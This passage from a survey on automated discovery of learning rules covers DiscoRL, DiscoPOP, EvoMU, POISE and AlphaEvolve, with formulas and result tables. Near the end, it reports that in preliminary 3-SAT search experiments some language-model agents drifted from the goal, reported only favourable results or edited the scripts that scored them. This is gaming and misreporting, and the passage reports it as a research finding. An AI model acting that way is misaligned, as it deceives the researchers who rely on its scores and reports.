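The first term makes the chosen action more likely if π̂ is positive and less likely if it is negative. The second term moves y towards ŷ, where D measures how far apart they are and α sets the term's weight. At first y has no influence on behaviour. It becomes useful only if the search finds a way for LPG to use it when computing π̂, which makes the problem hard. Oh and colleagues needed several additional penalties to keep the search stable.

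LPG was trained by meta-gradients on 15 toy environments, mostly small grid worlds. After training, a separate network could recover the usual predictions of future reward from y, both for the discount used in training and for shorter horizons, even though the design did not require y to encode future reward. A version of LPG that used conventional predictions instead did much worse.

LPG beat A2C on most of the toy environments. The outer loop used a hand-designed rule of the same family as A2C, so on these tasks the search found a better rule than the one it used. In principle, such a rule could replace the one in the outer loop and help find a still better rule, which would be a small example of the feedback described in the first section.

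LPG had never trained on anything like an Atari game, yet its agents outscored humans on 14 Atari games. It still did worse than A2C on Atari overall, but its Atari results improved quickly as Oh and colleagues added toy environments to its training. *Discovering General Reinforcement Learning Algorithms with Adversarial Environment Design* (2023) describes an attempt to choose the training environments automatically by looking for grid worlds where LPG did worse than a reference algorithm.

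### How DiscoRL works

DiscoRL is a larger version of this design, trained on much harder environments. *disco rl* (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025), an online summary of their *Nature* article, describes a rule network that takes in an agent's predictions and rewards and defines the loss the agent should minimise.

Each agent has five outputs, listed in a reader's commentary on the article, *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026):

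- the policy, π(s)
- a vector y(s) that depends on the state and has no assigned meaning
- a vector z(s, a) for each possible action, also with no assigned meaning
- a conventional prediction of future reward, q(s, a)
- an auxiliary prediction of the agent's own policy, p(s, a).

The rule network processes short stretches of experience backwards, as LPG does, and outputs targets for π, y and z. The agent's loss adds up the distances from these targets, plus separate terms for q and p:

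L = D(π̂, π) + D(ŷ, y) + D(ẑ, z) + L(q, p)

The rule network starts with random weights, so its targets are useless at first. The system runs a large population of agents, each in its own environment, and updates them all with the same rule network. After a number of updates, it measures how well the agents perform and calculates how a change to the rule network would have changed their performance. This is the meta-gradient, the product of how an agent's weights depend on the rule and how its performance depends on those weights.

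In the two-point example from the first section, the rule is just the learning rate r. One training step takes w from 0 to 10r, so w changes by 10 for each unit of r. At r = 0.1, w is 1 and the slope of the loss is 5(1 − 2) = −5. Multiplying the two gives 10 × −5 = −50, the same figure as before. DiscoRL does this calculation for all the weights of the rule network together, over several successive updates, and averages the results across the agents.

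Each update in the chain already contains a gradient, so the computer must differentiate through gradients and store a lot of intermediate data. In *Scalable Meta-Learning via Mixed-Mode Differentiation*, Kemaev, Calian and colleagues (2025) found a more efficient order for these calculations that gives exactly the same answer. In a representative test, it cut memory use by up to 95 per cent and running time by 25 per cent. All five researchers also worked on DiscoRL, which used the technique.

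Memory limits how many updates the meta-gradient can cover, so it favours rules that help soon and can miss effects that appear only later in training. The evolved losses of 2018 did not have this bias, because the outer loop scored agents at the end of training.

### Scores and cost

The DeepMind team ran the search twice. The first run used 57 Atari games and produced a rule called Disco57. The second added ProcGen, a set of games with randomly generated levels, and DMLab-30, a set of 30 tasks in three-dimensional worlds, and produced Disco103. In each case, the team then fixed the rule and used it to train new agents from scratch. *Paper Notes* gives these figures:

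| | Disco57 | Disco103 |
|---|---|---|
| Agents in the search | 128 | 206 |
| Computing power | 1,024 TPU v3 cores for 64 hours | 2,048 TPU v3 cores for 60 hours |
| Atari | 13.86 | Similar |
| ProcGen | Above published methods | Higher, but used in the search |
| Crafter, a survival game | Competitive | Human level |
| NetHack, a dungeon game | Third on a 2021 leaderboard | Higher |
| Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle | Lower than Disco103 | Close to the best hand-designed system |

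The Atari figure is the average of the middle half of the scores, on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is a human player. It was higher than the figure for any published hand-designed rule, including MuZero, an earlier DeepMind system that plans ahead. DiscoRL also needed less running time than MuZero.

However, although the agents were new, the search had selected the rule for how well it trained agents on those same 57 games. Results on games left out of the search are better evidence. These were all the non-Atari games for Disco57, and Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban for Disco103. DiscoRL also worked with larger agents and more data than the search had used, which many methods discovered at small scale fail to do.

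A TPU v3 chip has two cores, so the two searches used about 1,400 and 2,600 chip-days. The searches that led to Lion used about 3,000 chip-days on an older chip. Disco57 reached its best form after about 600 million steps per game, roughly as many as it usually takes to train three agents on each game. This figure covers only the successful run and excludes the work of designing the search.

#### More varied environments

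Disco103 did about as well as Disco57 on Atari and better on every other reported benchmark. Its search used nearly twice as much computing power and 60 per cent more agents, which may explain part of the gain. Oh and colleagues found that results improved with the number, diversity and complexity of the environments and with total experience. They suggest that automated methods may come to lead the design of reinforcement-learning algorithms. Researchers would then spend less time inventing rules and more time building environments, which could become the scarce input.

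#### What the rule predicts

The team also examined what y and z had come to represent. According to *Paper Notes*, they often jumped shortly before an important event, such as a large reward. They also carried information about how uncertain the agent's future choices would be, and they depended on different parts of the screen than the policy and the conventional predictions did. Disturbing the predictions for later steps strongly changed the targets for earlier steps, so the search had found a form of bootstrapping on its own.

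These results suggest that y and z add something to ordinary predictions of future reward, but nobody has yet fully explained what they mean. DQNReg is easier to understand and reuse, since anyone can add its extra term in one line of code. DiscoRL is a set of network weights, and the team has released the weights for Disco103.

#### What people still designed

People chose the environments, the structure of the agent and of the rule network, the distance measure in the loss, and the method for computing meta-gradients. They also gave each agent the conventional prediction q, which LPG did not use. DiscoRL therefore searched a much wider space than tuning a few constants would, but a much narrower one than AutoML-Zero, which had to evolve even gradient descent.

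### Tests by other researchers in 2026

Gaspard (2026), in *GREMLIN*, repeated the search on a small scale with a different kind of training game. Random neural networks determined how each game responded to actions and which actions it rewarded. Gaspard selected sixteen in which an agent could learn something useful, and ran the search for 225 million agent steps, less than 1 per cent of the 34 billion that Disco57 needed.

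The resulting rule was better than its random starting point on all 26 games in the study. On four generated games that the search had not used, it closed 96 per cent of the gap between random play and DQN. It did less well on six games designed by people, where Gaspard also tested Disco103. The average scores of five agents were as follows, with higher numbers better:

| Game | Untrained rule | GREMLIN | Disco103 | DQN |
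|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −499 | −227 | −97 | −82 |
| Lunar Lander | −185 | 47 | 94 | 188 |
| Breakout | 1.4 | 3.5 | 1.6 | 9.2 |
| Space Invaders | 150 | 178 | 220 | 297 |
| Qbert | 161 | 282 | 874 | 409 |
| Seaquest | 75 | 189 | 441 | 389 |

DQN, a much older rule, beat Disco103 on four of the six. This does not contradict the *Nature* results, because Gaspard's agents were small networks that read the Atari console's memory instead of the screen, and they trained for 4 million steps, while DeepMind's Atari tests ran for 200 million. Disco103 was also still improving on Qbert, where its score rose from 327 to 874 between 500,000 and 4 million steps. The comparison shows that a rule can lead on a large benchmark without being the best choice for a small agent with little experience.

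Disco103's rule network has a memory that persists from one update to the next. In *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, Luo (2026) tested the effect of resetting this memory to zero after every update. In Catch, a simple game about catching a falling ball, Disco103 normally learned well when the rewards were multiplied by anything from 0.001 to 1,000. With the memory reset, it failed when the multiplier was below 1. The memory therefore helps the rule cope with small rewards, which hand-designed rules often handle by rescaling.

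Luo also reversed the effect of the actions partway through training. Disco103 seemed to recover much better than DQN, leading by 0.52 on a measure of performance after the change. But both methods learn partly from stored experience, and they stored different amounts. With equal storage, DQN led by 0.09, and it led by 0.32 when Luo cleared the stored experience at the moment of the change. As with Lion, some of the apparent advantage came from how the researchers had set up the baseline. Disco103 also did not clearly improve exploration. In a task where the reward lies at the end of a long sequence of correct moves, it reached the same depth as A2C and DQN.

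In *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation*, Luo and Li (2026) tested Disco103 on tasks where several agents learn together, which its training environments did not include. They compared it with MAPPO, a version of PPO for teams. In Overcooked, a cooking game for two, MAPPO scored 18.5 with the partner it had trained with. With unfamiliar partners, it scored 3.0 and Disco103 scored 10.0. In a navigation task, brief training raised a Disco103 team's score by 1.07. But when Luo and Li paired a trained agent with its partner's untrained version, the score was 0.12 lower than before training, so the agent's own skill had not improved. With eight times as much training, Disco103 overtook MAPPO on that task.

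### Whether the rule works for language models

Reinforcement learning is now a major part of training language models, so a better rule could directly improve the systems that do AI research. But all the tests described here used games or simulated control tasks, and it is unclear whether any laboratory has trained a language model with DiscoRL.

The released rule would need changes to fit a language model. Luo notes that the agent predicts future reward with 601 numbers for every possible action. An Atari game has at most 18 actions, but a language model that picks each token from a vocabulary of 100,000 would need 60 million numbers per token. Designers would have to simplify the agent's outputs, and the rule might then work less well. They could also run a new search on language models, but Kemaev and colleagues consider it an open question whether this kind of meta-gradient can work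 with networks of billions of weights.

Researchers have instead searched for better versions of individual parts of the rules already used to train language models. *Beyond KL Divergence* (2026) describes a search within GRPO, a hand-designed rule for training models to reason. The search uses evolution strategies, the method behind the evolved losses of 2018, to look for a better formula for limiting how far each update moves the model from its previous behaviour. Language models can also write new rules as code. In *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*, Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025) pointed out that researchers had rarely compared the ways of finding such rules, so it is still unclear when meta-gradients are worth the computation they require.

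## DiscoPOP and its successors: language models that write training objectives

The search behind DiscoRL produced network weights that nobody can fully interpret. A language model can instead write a learning rule as a few lines of readable code, drawing on published research. In 2024, researchers from Sakana AI, Oxford and Cambridge asked GPT-4 to write new losses for training language models on human preferences. Their best-known result, DiscoPOP, did somewhat better than the standard loss on dialogue and about as well on summaries. In 2026, other groups used similar methods to make models forget data, to train them to reason, and to write complete reinforcement-learning rules.

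### Learning from pairs of answers

After pretraining, developers train a language model to favor the answers people prefer. Each training example has a prompt, a preferred answer (y⁺) and a rejected answer (y⁻).

The original method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, has two stages. Developers first train a reward model r that scores each answer. They fit it so that the probability of a person preferring answer y⁺ over answer y⁻ is σ(r(y⁺) − r(y⁻)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a probability. They then use reinforcement learning to raise the language model's reward, with a penalty for drifting away from the reference model, a frozen copy of the starting model. A constant β scales the penalty.

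Direct preference optimisation (DPO), from 2023, needs neither the reward model nor the reinforcement learning. It relies on a known result: the model π that best balances reward against drift gives each answer a probability proportional to π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β), where π_ref is the reference model. Solving for the reward gives β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)), plus a constant that is the same for both answers and cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. The difference in reward is therefore β times the log-ratio difference ρ:

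ρ = log(π(y⁺)/π_ref(y⁺)) − log(π(y⁻)/π_ref(y⁻))

Putting βρ into the formula for people's preferences and taking the negative logarithm gives the DPO loss:

L = −log σ(βρ) = log(1 + exp(−βρ))

Suppose the reference model gives the preferred answer a log-probability of −50 and the rejected one −48. After some training, the model being trained gives them −46 and −54. Then ρ = 4 − (−6) = 10. With β = 0.05, the loss is log(1 + e^−0.5) ≈ 0.47, down from 0.69 at the start, when the two models were identical and ρ was 0.

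Researchers soon proposed alternatives to DPO. SLiC uses the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − βρ), and IPO uses the squared error, (βρ − 1)². As Sakana AI pointed out, such methods often differ by only a few lines of code, which makes them well suited to automated search.

### The DiscoPOP loop

Lu, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models*, told GPT-4 that it was a machine-learning researcher testing losses. The prompt encouraged it to be creative and to refer to earlier literature where possible. It also contained the code of four published losses with their scores. Each round then had four steps:

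1. GPT-4 wrote down its reasoning, a name for the new loss, and a Python function. The function took in four log-probabilities, one for each answer under each model, and returned the loss.
2. A unit test checked that the function ran and returned output of the right shape. If it failed, GPT-4 received the error message and tried again.
3. The system trained a Gemma model with 7 billion weights on a set of about 7,000 preference pairs. Only the loss changed between runs, and β was always 0.05.
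4. The trained model answered the 80 questions of MT-Bench, a dialogue test on which GPT-4 grades answers from 0 to 10. The average grade went back to the GPT-4 that was writing the losses.

The search tested about 100 losses. Each training run took half an hour on eight A100 chips, for a total of about 17 chip-days. The searches that led to Lion took about 3,000 chip-days on an older chip. Because GPT-4 wrote plausible candidates, Lu and colleagues could test each one on a model of useful size instead of a much smaller one.

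GPT-4's reasoning was often less reliable than its code. In a log that Lu and colleagues published, GPT-4's first candidate scored 7.71, and it wrongly wrote that this had beaten the hinge and squared losses, which had scored 7.88 and 7.84. Two rounds later it described a score of 7.74 as better than DPO's 7.89. Despite these errors, its fourth candidate scored 7.86.

Lu and colleagues also tried the loop on CIFAR-10, the image benchmark used to test Baikal. GPT-4 began with cross-entropy with softened labels, moved on to squared error, and then combined the two, improving accuracy along the way. The best losses also worked on other networks and in training runs 20 times as long. When the researchers withheld the scores, GPT-4 did worse and stopped refining its ideas.

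### A loss with a dip in it

DiscoPOP blends the DPO loss with an exponential loss:

L = (1 − s) log(1 + exp(−βρ)) + s exp(−βρ), where s = σ(βρ/0.05)

The weight s moves from 0 to 1 as ρ rises, so the formula changes from one loss to the other as the model learns a pair. At β = 0.05, the setting used in the search, s is simply σ(ρ), and the loss takes these values:

| ρ | Weight on the exponential, s | DPO loss | DiscoPOP loss |
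|---|---|---|---|
| −40 | 0.00 | 2.127 | 2.127 |
| −10 | 0.00 | 0.974 | 0.974 |
| −2.37 | 0.09 | 0.754 | 0.786 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.847 |
| 1.44 | 0.81 | 0.658 | 0.878 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.474 | 0.607 |
| 40 | 1.00 | 0.127 | 0.135 |

The DPO loss falls throughout its column. DiscoPOP falls to 0.786 at ρ = −2.37, rises to 0.878 at ρ = 1.44, and then falls again. A convex function cannot do this, because once it starts to rise it never falls again. Both losses in the blend are convex, and the dip comes from the changing weight.

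Training starts at ρ = 0, on the rising part. Gradient descent on a single pair would therefore begin by lowering ρ, making the preferred answer less likely relative to the rejected one. The dip is shallow and narrow, and in practice most pairs get past it. On a film-review task, only 1.35 per cent of the training pairs lay between the dip and the hump. The two reviews in these pairs were unusually similar in sentiment, so Lu and colleagues suggest that pairs with unreliable labels may get stuck in the dip. However, any loss would probably leave pairs that are hard to tell apart near ρ = 0, so the similarity of these reviews does not show that the dip helps.

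### Results and weaknesses

Lu and colleagues listed the seven best losses and tested them on tasks that the search had not used. These are some of the results:

| Loss | MT-Bench (search score) | Wins against GPT-4 | Same, adjusted for length | Summaries: wins against human choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 7.888 | 11.2% | 12.8% | 88.3% |
| DPO, published model | 7.810 | 12.0% | 14.7% | not tested |
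| DBAQL | 7.978 | 10.7% | 11.4% | 84.7% |
| PADLL | 7.941 | 14.1% | 14.9% | 88.5% |
| DiscoPOP | 7.916 | 13.2% | 14.8% | 87.6% |
| PFL | 7.900 | 8.2% | 10.7% | 79.8% |

The search scores differ very little. DiscoPOP led DPO by only 0.028, while a model that other researchers had trained with DPO scored 0.078 below the team's own DPO model. DBAQL, the winner of the search, did worse than DPO on all three other measures in the table, which is consistent with the winner's curse.

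DiscoPOP ranked sixth of the seven losses in the search. Lu and colleagues chose it for its unusual shape and its good results on the new tasks, so those tasks also influenced the selection. Its 2-point lead over DPO in comparisons against GPT-4 is inconclusive because each figure has a standard error of about 1 point. After adjustment for length, it was level with the published DPO model. GPT-4 judged all these tests, so a loss that produces answers GPT-4 rates highly would do well in all of them.

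In the film-review task, which was scored by a separate classifier, DiscoPOP earned more reward than DPO for the same drift from the reference model when β was between 0.025 and 0.1. It struggled to converge when β was 0.01 or less, or 2.5 or more. The search had used only β = 0.05, and in five of the seven listed losses GPT-4's code failed to multiply ρ by β everywhere it should have. The formula above is a version the researchers corrected by hand.

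Even in the corrected version, the dip moves as β changes. At β = 0.01 the dip is at ρ = −11.9 and the hump is at 7.2, so a pair's ρ has to rise five times as far to get out. This fits the result at that setting, where the model got stuck writing mostly negative reviews when it was supposed to write positive ones.

Sakana AI described the project as a step towards a language model that repeatedly improves itself. In the DiscoPOP experiment, GPT-4 did not improve itself, because the losses it wrote were used to train a much smaller model. Lu and colleagues suggested that future work could have the trained models write the next losses.

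#### Other losses for preference data

Some of the losses that people designed after DPO change more than the shape of the curve. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an overview of the field, describes three examples:

- KTO learns from single answers marked as desirable or undesirable, so it does not need pairs.
- ORPO adds a preference penalty to ordinary fine-tuning and does without the reference model.
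- SimPO also drops the reference model and scores an answer by its average log-probability per token.

GPT-4 could also have left out the reference model, but the functions it wrote did not take answer length as an input, so it could not have found SimPO.

Even a perfect search over preference losses may add little to AI progress. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) compares many variants of DPO under matched conditions. Changing the loss typically moved the results by about 1 percentage point, compared with about 10 for the general training method and about 50 for the size of the model. The rankings also depended on the task, with SimPO placing fifth of five on one and second on another. The paper recommends that practitioners simply use DPO.

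### EvoMU: losses for forgetting

Machine unlearning removes the influence of particular training data, such as private or copyrighted text, without retraining the model from scratch. The loss has to lower the probability of the text to be forgotten while preserving the rest of what the model has learned.

*EvoMU* (Batorski and Swoboda, 2026) searched for such losses with Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a language model with only 4 billion weights. Each candidate was a Python function of four quantities: the average log-probabilities of the data to forget and the data to keep, each under both the current model and the original. The candidate also specified how long to train.

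The proposer wrote 10 losses, then 5 variations on each of the best 5, then 10 on each of the best 3 of those variations. Each run produced 65 candidates and took 10 to 20 hours on two A100 chips. Half of each candidate's score came from forgetting and half from keeping other abilities.

Batorski and Swoboda ran a new search for each benchmark. In TOFU, a model must forget 5 or 10 per cent of a set of fictional authors. WMDP concerns hazardous knowledge of biology, and MUSE concerns news articles and the Harry Potter books. The table compares the results with SimNPO, a leading hand-designed loss. Its last column shows the results of using the loss found for TOFU-5% unchanged on the other benchmarks.

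| Benchmark and measure | SimNPO | Loss found for this benchmark | Loss found for TOFU-5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU-5%, general usefulness | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| TOFU-10%, general usefulness | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| WMDP, hazardous questions answered wrongly | 75% | 75% | 67% |
| WMDP, general questions answered correctly | 44% | 53% | 62% |
| MUSE Books, verbatim recall of the books (lower is better) | 0 | 0 | 40 |
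| MUSE Books, permitted knowledge kept | 48 | 54 | 47 |

The TOFU-5% loss transferred well to TOFU-10%, even with a different and much smaller model. On WMDP, the model trained with it forgot less of the target material but retained more of its other knowledge. On MUSE Books, the model retained much of the text it was supposed to forget. Batorski and Swoboda conclude that each unlearning problem needs its own loss. The losses were tested only on small models, with 1 to 8 billion weights, so it is unknown whether they would work on a frontier model.

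To check that the evolved loss's gain did not come from better settings, the researchers tuned SimNPO on TOFU-10% with an extensive grid search. Its best version still scored well below the evolved loss in their overall comparison. They also sampled up to 50 losses from the language model without evolution, and the best of these matched the hand-designed losses on TOFU-5%. Evolution improved on that result. Much of the success came from the pool of candidates, as in Li and Talwalkar's study of random search, but here the language model supplied the good candidates instead of human experts. Some of the sampled losses were nonsensical and made the forbidden answers more likely, but none of these reached the final round.

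Unlearning is often shallow, so a little retraining can bring the knowledge back. On WMDP, Batorski and Swoboda retrained each model on a fifth of the forgotten data. The effect of the hand-designed losses quickly wore off, while that of the evolved loss lasted for about 800 training steps. After that, all the models ended up at a similar level.

### POISE: variants of GRPO

GRPO trains a model to reason by having it answer the same question several times and comparing the answers. The advantage of an answer, which determines how strongly training reinforces it, is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. If one answer in eight is right and earns a reward of 1, and the rest earn 0, the average is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33. The right answer gets an advantage of 2.6 and each wrong one gets −0.4.

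*From AI Assistant to AI Scientist* (Xia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes POISE, a system built to improve on this rule. Gemini 3 Pro proposed changes to the loss, the advantage or the penalties, wrote the code, and diagnosed each result. An archive stored the proposals, code, diagnoses and training curves, and Gemini drew on it for later proposals. POISE evaluated each candidate by using it to train a mathematics model with 1.5 billion weights on 5,000 problems, then giving the model six mathematics tests.

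POISE tested GRPO and 63 variants. The best variant raised the weighted average from 47.8 to 52.5. Its largest gain was on AIME25, where the share of problems solved at least once in 32 attempts rose from 26.7 to 43.3 per cent.

AIME25 has only 30 problems, so this is a rise from 8 to 13 problems solved. Because AIME25 has a high weight in the average, these five extra problems account for 3.3 of the 4.6 points gained. The three largest tests changed by +1.2, −0.4 and −0.1 points. The researchers report the same weighted average that the system used to choose which variants to develop, so the winner's curse applies in full. Every variant used the same settings, so the comparison is with standard GRPO, not a tuned version.

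#### What the winning variant changed

The winning variant combines two ideas, which Xia and colleagues name "analytic-variance scaling" and "validity masking". The first replaces GRPO's standard deviation with the square root of the average squared reward minus the squared average reward. The two formulas are algebraically identical, apart from how each avoids division by a number close to zero, so the group of eight again gives √(0.125 − 0.0156) ≈ 0.33. The intermediate variant that introduced this idea gained 3.1 points, but it also added a stricter penalty for badly formatted answers and changed another setting, and Xia and colleagues acknowledge that the gain reflects several changes together.

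Validity masking changes which answers training reinforces. Suppose a badly formatted answer earns −1, a well-formatted wrong answer earns 0, and a group has six badly formatted answers and two well-formatted wrong ones. The average is −0.75, so the two well-formatted answers are above average and training reinforces them. With masking, the average includes only the well-formatted answers, so it is 0 and those two answers get no reinforcement.

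Keeping mediocre candidates in the archive also proved useful. The winning variant descended from one that scored 44.2, below GRPO. In 11 of 21 rounds, the best descendant did not come from the highest-scoring parent selected.

Xia and colleagues then asked the system, in plain language, to favour shorter answers. Of ten new variants, four gave shorter answers and also scored higher than GRPO. The best variant cut the average length by 29 per cent and scored 51.7. All these results come from small models tested on mathematics, and Xia and colleagues say it is not yet established whether the variants work on other tasks.

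### Complete rules, with the usual methods forbidden

Most reinforcement-learning rules predict future reward and use bootstrapping. Sygkounas, Loutfi and Persson (2026) tested whether a language model could invent a different kind of rule in *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models*. They forbade bootstrapping, along with actor-critic designs, in which a learned prediction of reward guides the policy.

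Each candidate was a complete update rule in code, and the agent's network and optimiser stayed fixed. The language model either rewrote one component of a rule or combined two rules that scored well but had dissimilar code. Every candidate was tested by training agents on five control tasks with five random seeds each. A run had ten generations, and each generation produced 24 new candidates in each of several separate populations. A generation took about 30 hours on four A100 chips.

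GPT-5.2 reached a final score of 0.65 to 0.69 on a scale from 0 to 1, while Claude 4.5 Opus reached 0.37 to 0.47. Each model had only two runs, so the difference is weak evidence about the models in general. The two best rules, CG-FPD and DF-CWP-CP, both learn to predict how the environment will respond and use those predictions to plan a few steps ahead. CG-FPD trains the policy to imitate the plans, and DF-CWP-CP improves the policy by differentiating through the predicted steps.

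Among the five training tasks, both evolved rules beat the hand-designed ones on Mountain Car, and DF-CWP-CP also beat them on Lunar Lander. The results below are for five tasks that the search had not used, and higher numbers are better. SAC is a hand-designed rule for continuous control.

| Task | PPO | SAC | CG-FPD | DF-CWP-CP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | −3.2 | −2.1 | −2.7 | −5.4 |
| Swimmer | 95 | 88 | 248 | 220 |
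| Inverted Pendulum | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Walker2d | 3,163 | 4,595 | 1,604 | 1,298 |
| Pusher | −25.5 | −25.5 | −27.2 | −39.9 |

The evolved rules won clearly on Swimmer, tied on one task and lost to SAC on the other three. Sygkounas and colleagues had tuned the evolved rules' internal settings after the search, which may have raised their scores. All the agents used a small network with two hidden layers, so the results don't show how the rules would perform with larger ones.

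When the researchers added the forbidden method, a conventional prediction of future reward, to CG-FPD, its best scores fell on all three tasks they tried but varied less between seeds.

### New ideas or new combinations

Sygkounas and colleagues acknowledge that their rules recombine existing mechanisms and contain no fundamentally new form of update. Planning with a learned model and imitating a planner are established techniques. Forbidding the most popular methods only changed which known ideas the language model combined.

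DiscoPOP also combines existing losses. Of the seven losses that Lu and colleagues listed, six mix two of the logistic, hinge and exponential losses. The seventh, PADLL, is the DPO loss with half the weight on pairs where ρ is negative, and it did about as well as DiscoPOP. Sakana AI argues that GPT-4 was combining ideas that complement each other, not just picking from the literature at random. The dip in DiscoPOP's loss curve supports this to some extent, because none of the losses it combines has one.

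A method can have a new name or formula without being new, as POISE's analytic variance shows. *When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?* (2025) offers a formal check that rewrites each preference loss in a standard form and compares the results. SimPO and ORPO, which different groups published as separate methods, have the same standard form. KTO cannot be reduced in this way, so it is a different kind of objective. A search could apply such a check before training to avoid testing the same loss twice.

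A search that does not use a language model has less opportunity to copy. *Meta-Learning Objectives for Preference Optimization* (2024) searches over the parameters of a flexible mathematical formula, tuning them on simulated robots and then transferring the resulting loss to language models. The paper suggests combining this approach with DiscoPOP, since the two change different parts of the loss.

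Recombination can still be useful, and human researchers do a lot of it. But it makes these searches depend on published ideas, which so far have come from people.

### What makes a good proposer

*What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) ran the same evolutionary loop with 15 language models on eight tasks, including planning routes, packing bins and finding equations. It analysed about 72,000 candidates.

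Models that solved a task well without search usually also did well with search, but this explained only part of the difference between models. DeepSeek-V3, for example, was the best in the first generation but did not make the largest gains afterward. How often a model improved on the best solution so far explained about twice as much of the variation. The models that did well in search made frequent small improvements and concentrated on a shrinking region of similar solutions, while the weaker ones kept jumping to distant solutions and occasionally found an improvement by chance.

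Novelty, measured as distance from all earlier solutions, did not predict success. It helped only when the rest of the search stayed concentrated around good solutions.

Frequent improvement and a good final score are linked partly by definition, because a run's final score is the result of its improvements. The researchers got stronger evidence from an experiment in which they paired models of similar ability and let the one that was worse at refining write some of the candidates. On route planning and bin packing, the results got steadily worse as the weaker refiner's share of the candidates grew. The effect was smaller and less consistent on prompt writing.

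Some cheaper models, such as Mistral's 24-billion-weight model, gave larger gains for their cost than stronger ones. EvoMU's success with a 4-billion-weight proposer fits this pattern. However, the study's models date from 2025 or earlier, and none of its tasks involved training a neural network. The study also rewarded steady progress over 30 generations, which may not be the best way to find an idea that starts out worse than existing methods, as the ancestor of POISE's best variant did.

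### Choosing what to optimise

All these searches optimise a proxy, a score that stands in for what the researchers want. A search can raise the proxy without getting closer to the goal, especially if it tries many candidates.

EvoMU gives an example. Unlearning should ideally produce a model that behaves as if it had never seen the data. On TOFU-5%, a model trained without data about the authors to be forgotten still had a word overlap of 0.39 with the correct answers, because a reasonable guess shares some words with the correct answer. EvoMU's model had an overlap of 0.00. This counted as better forgetting in the score, but it is further from the ideal than SimNPO's 0.26.

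The reinforcement-learning search scored each rule by the best result its agents reached at any point in training. Agents trained with the evolved rules reached high scores but often failed to hold them until the end. Scoring the final agents instead might have selected steadier rules. The two obvious proxies for quality gave conflicting results for DiscoPOP, which beat DPO on MT-Bench but was the least accurate of four losses at ranking the preferred answer above the rejected one in new pairs.

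In *Scientific discovery as meta-optimization*, Zhang, Sipling and Di Ventra (2026) let the objective change during the search. Their system looked for programs that solve 3-SAT, the logic puzzle of finding true-or-false values that satisfy a long list of conditions. The goal was to solve large puzzles, but testing programs on them takes a lot of computation, and a program that is fast on small puzzles may be slow on large ones.

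One language-model agent wrote solvers while another wrote formulas for judging them. The system ranked every solver by every formula and combined the rankings in a weighted vote. A formula got more weight if its ranking agreed with the others, and less as it aged. The search produced 414 solvers and 42 formulas. On puzzles with 2,560 variables, a tuned baseline needed more than 38 times as many steps as a leading solver.

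The vote corrected at least one misleading result. A formula written by experts, which extrapolated from small puzzles to large ones, ranked one solver second because its times on small puzzles happened to follow a very smooth curve. Nobody had tested that solver on more than 320 variables, and the combined vote ranked it 172nd. Voting cannot correct an error that most of the formulas share, so another agent reviewed the formulas and could change their weights.

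Zhang, Sipling and Di Ventra also ran the search with fixed objectives. Judging solvers only by their success on puzzles with 320 variables produced no progress in 62 attempts. In one run, the experts' formula led to the study's fastest solver, which handled puzzles with 2,560 variables, but a second run stopped at 640. The evolving vote reached 1,280 in the matching experiment and 1,810 in the original search. With so few runs, it is unclear whether an evolving objective finds better solvers than a good fixed one.

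In preliminary experiments, the researchers gave the agents more freedom. Some agents drifted from the goal, reported only favourable results or edited the scripts that scored them, so the final system restricted what each agent could change.

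## AlphaEvolve: evolved code in Google's training systems

Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve in May 2025. As in the search that led to DiscoPOP, a language model writes code and an automatic test scores it. Google has used the resulting code in its data centres and in the software that trains Gemini, its main family of language models. Gemini also writes AlphaEvolve's candidate programs, so this is an early case of a model helping to train its successors. The reported reduction in training time was 1 per cent. Several studies in 2026 found that simpler searches often perform nearly as well as the evolutionary search used in such systems.

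### From FunSearch to AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve's predecessor, FunSearch, evolved a single short function. Its best-known result was a record solution to the cap-set problem, which is to choose as many points as possible from a high-dimensional grid with no three on a line. At a success rate of 4 runs in 140, a team would need about 80 runs for a 90 per cent chance of finding that solution at least once.

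Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, list the main differences between the two systems:

| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| Code it can change | One Python function, up to 10–20 lines | Whole files in any language, up to hundreds of lines |
| Time to test a candidate | Up to 20 minutes on one processor | Hours, on many AI chips in parallel |
| Candidates per search | Millions | Thousands |
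| Language model | Small; larger ones did not help | Frontier models; stronger ones help |

The last row matters for takeoff because progress in AI can feed back into AlphaEvolve's search. A better language model improves AlphaEvolve's results, but it did not improve FunSearch's.

### How AlphaEvolve edits a program

The user supplies a working program, marks the blocks that the system may change, and writes an evaluator that returns one or more scores. AlphaEvolve then repeats five steps:

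1. It draws one program to improve from a database, plus several others as inspiration.
2. It builds a prompt from these programs, their scores and any background the user has added, such as equations or papers.
3. Gemini writes a change in the form of a "diff", which gives the exact lines to remove and the lines to put in their place.
4. The system applies the diff and runs the evaluator.
5. It stores the new program and its scores in the database.

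Diffs let the model alter a few lines of a long file without rewriting the rest. In one illustration, Gemini improves an image classifier by increasing its processing blocks from three to six and replacing the Adam optimiser with AdamW.

The database must keep good programs without letting one family dominate. Its design draws on two older methods: island models, which keep several populations that evolve mostly apart, and MAP-Elites, which sorts programs by their features and keeps the best of each kind.

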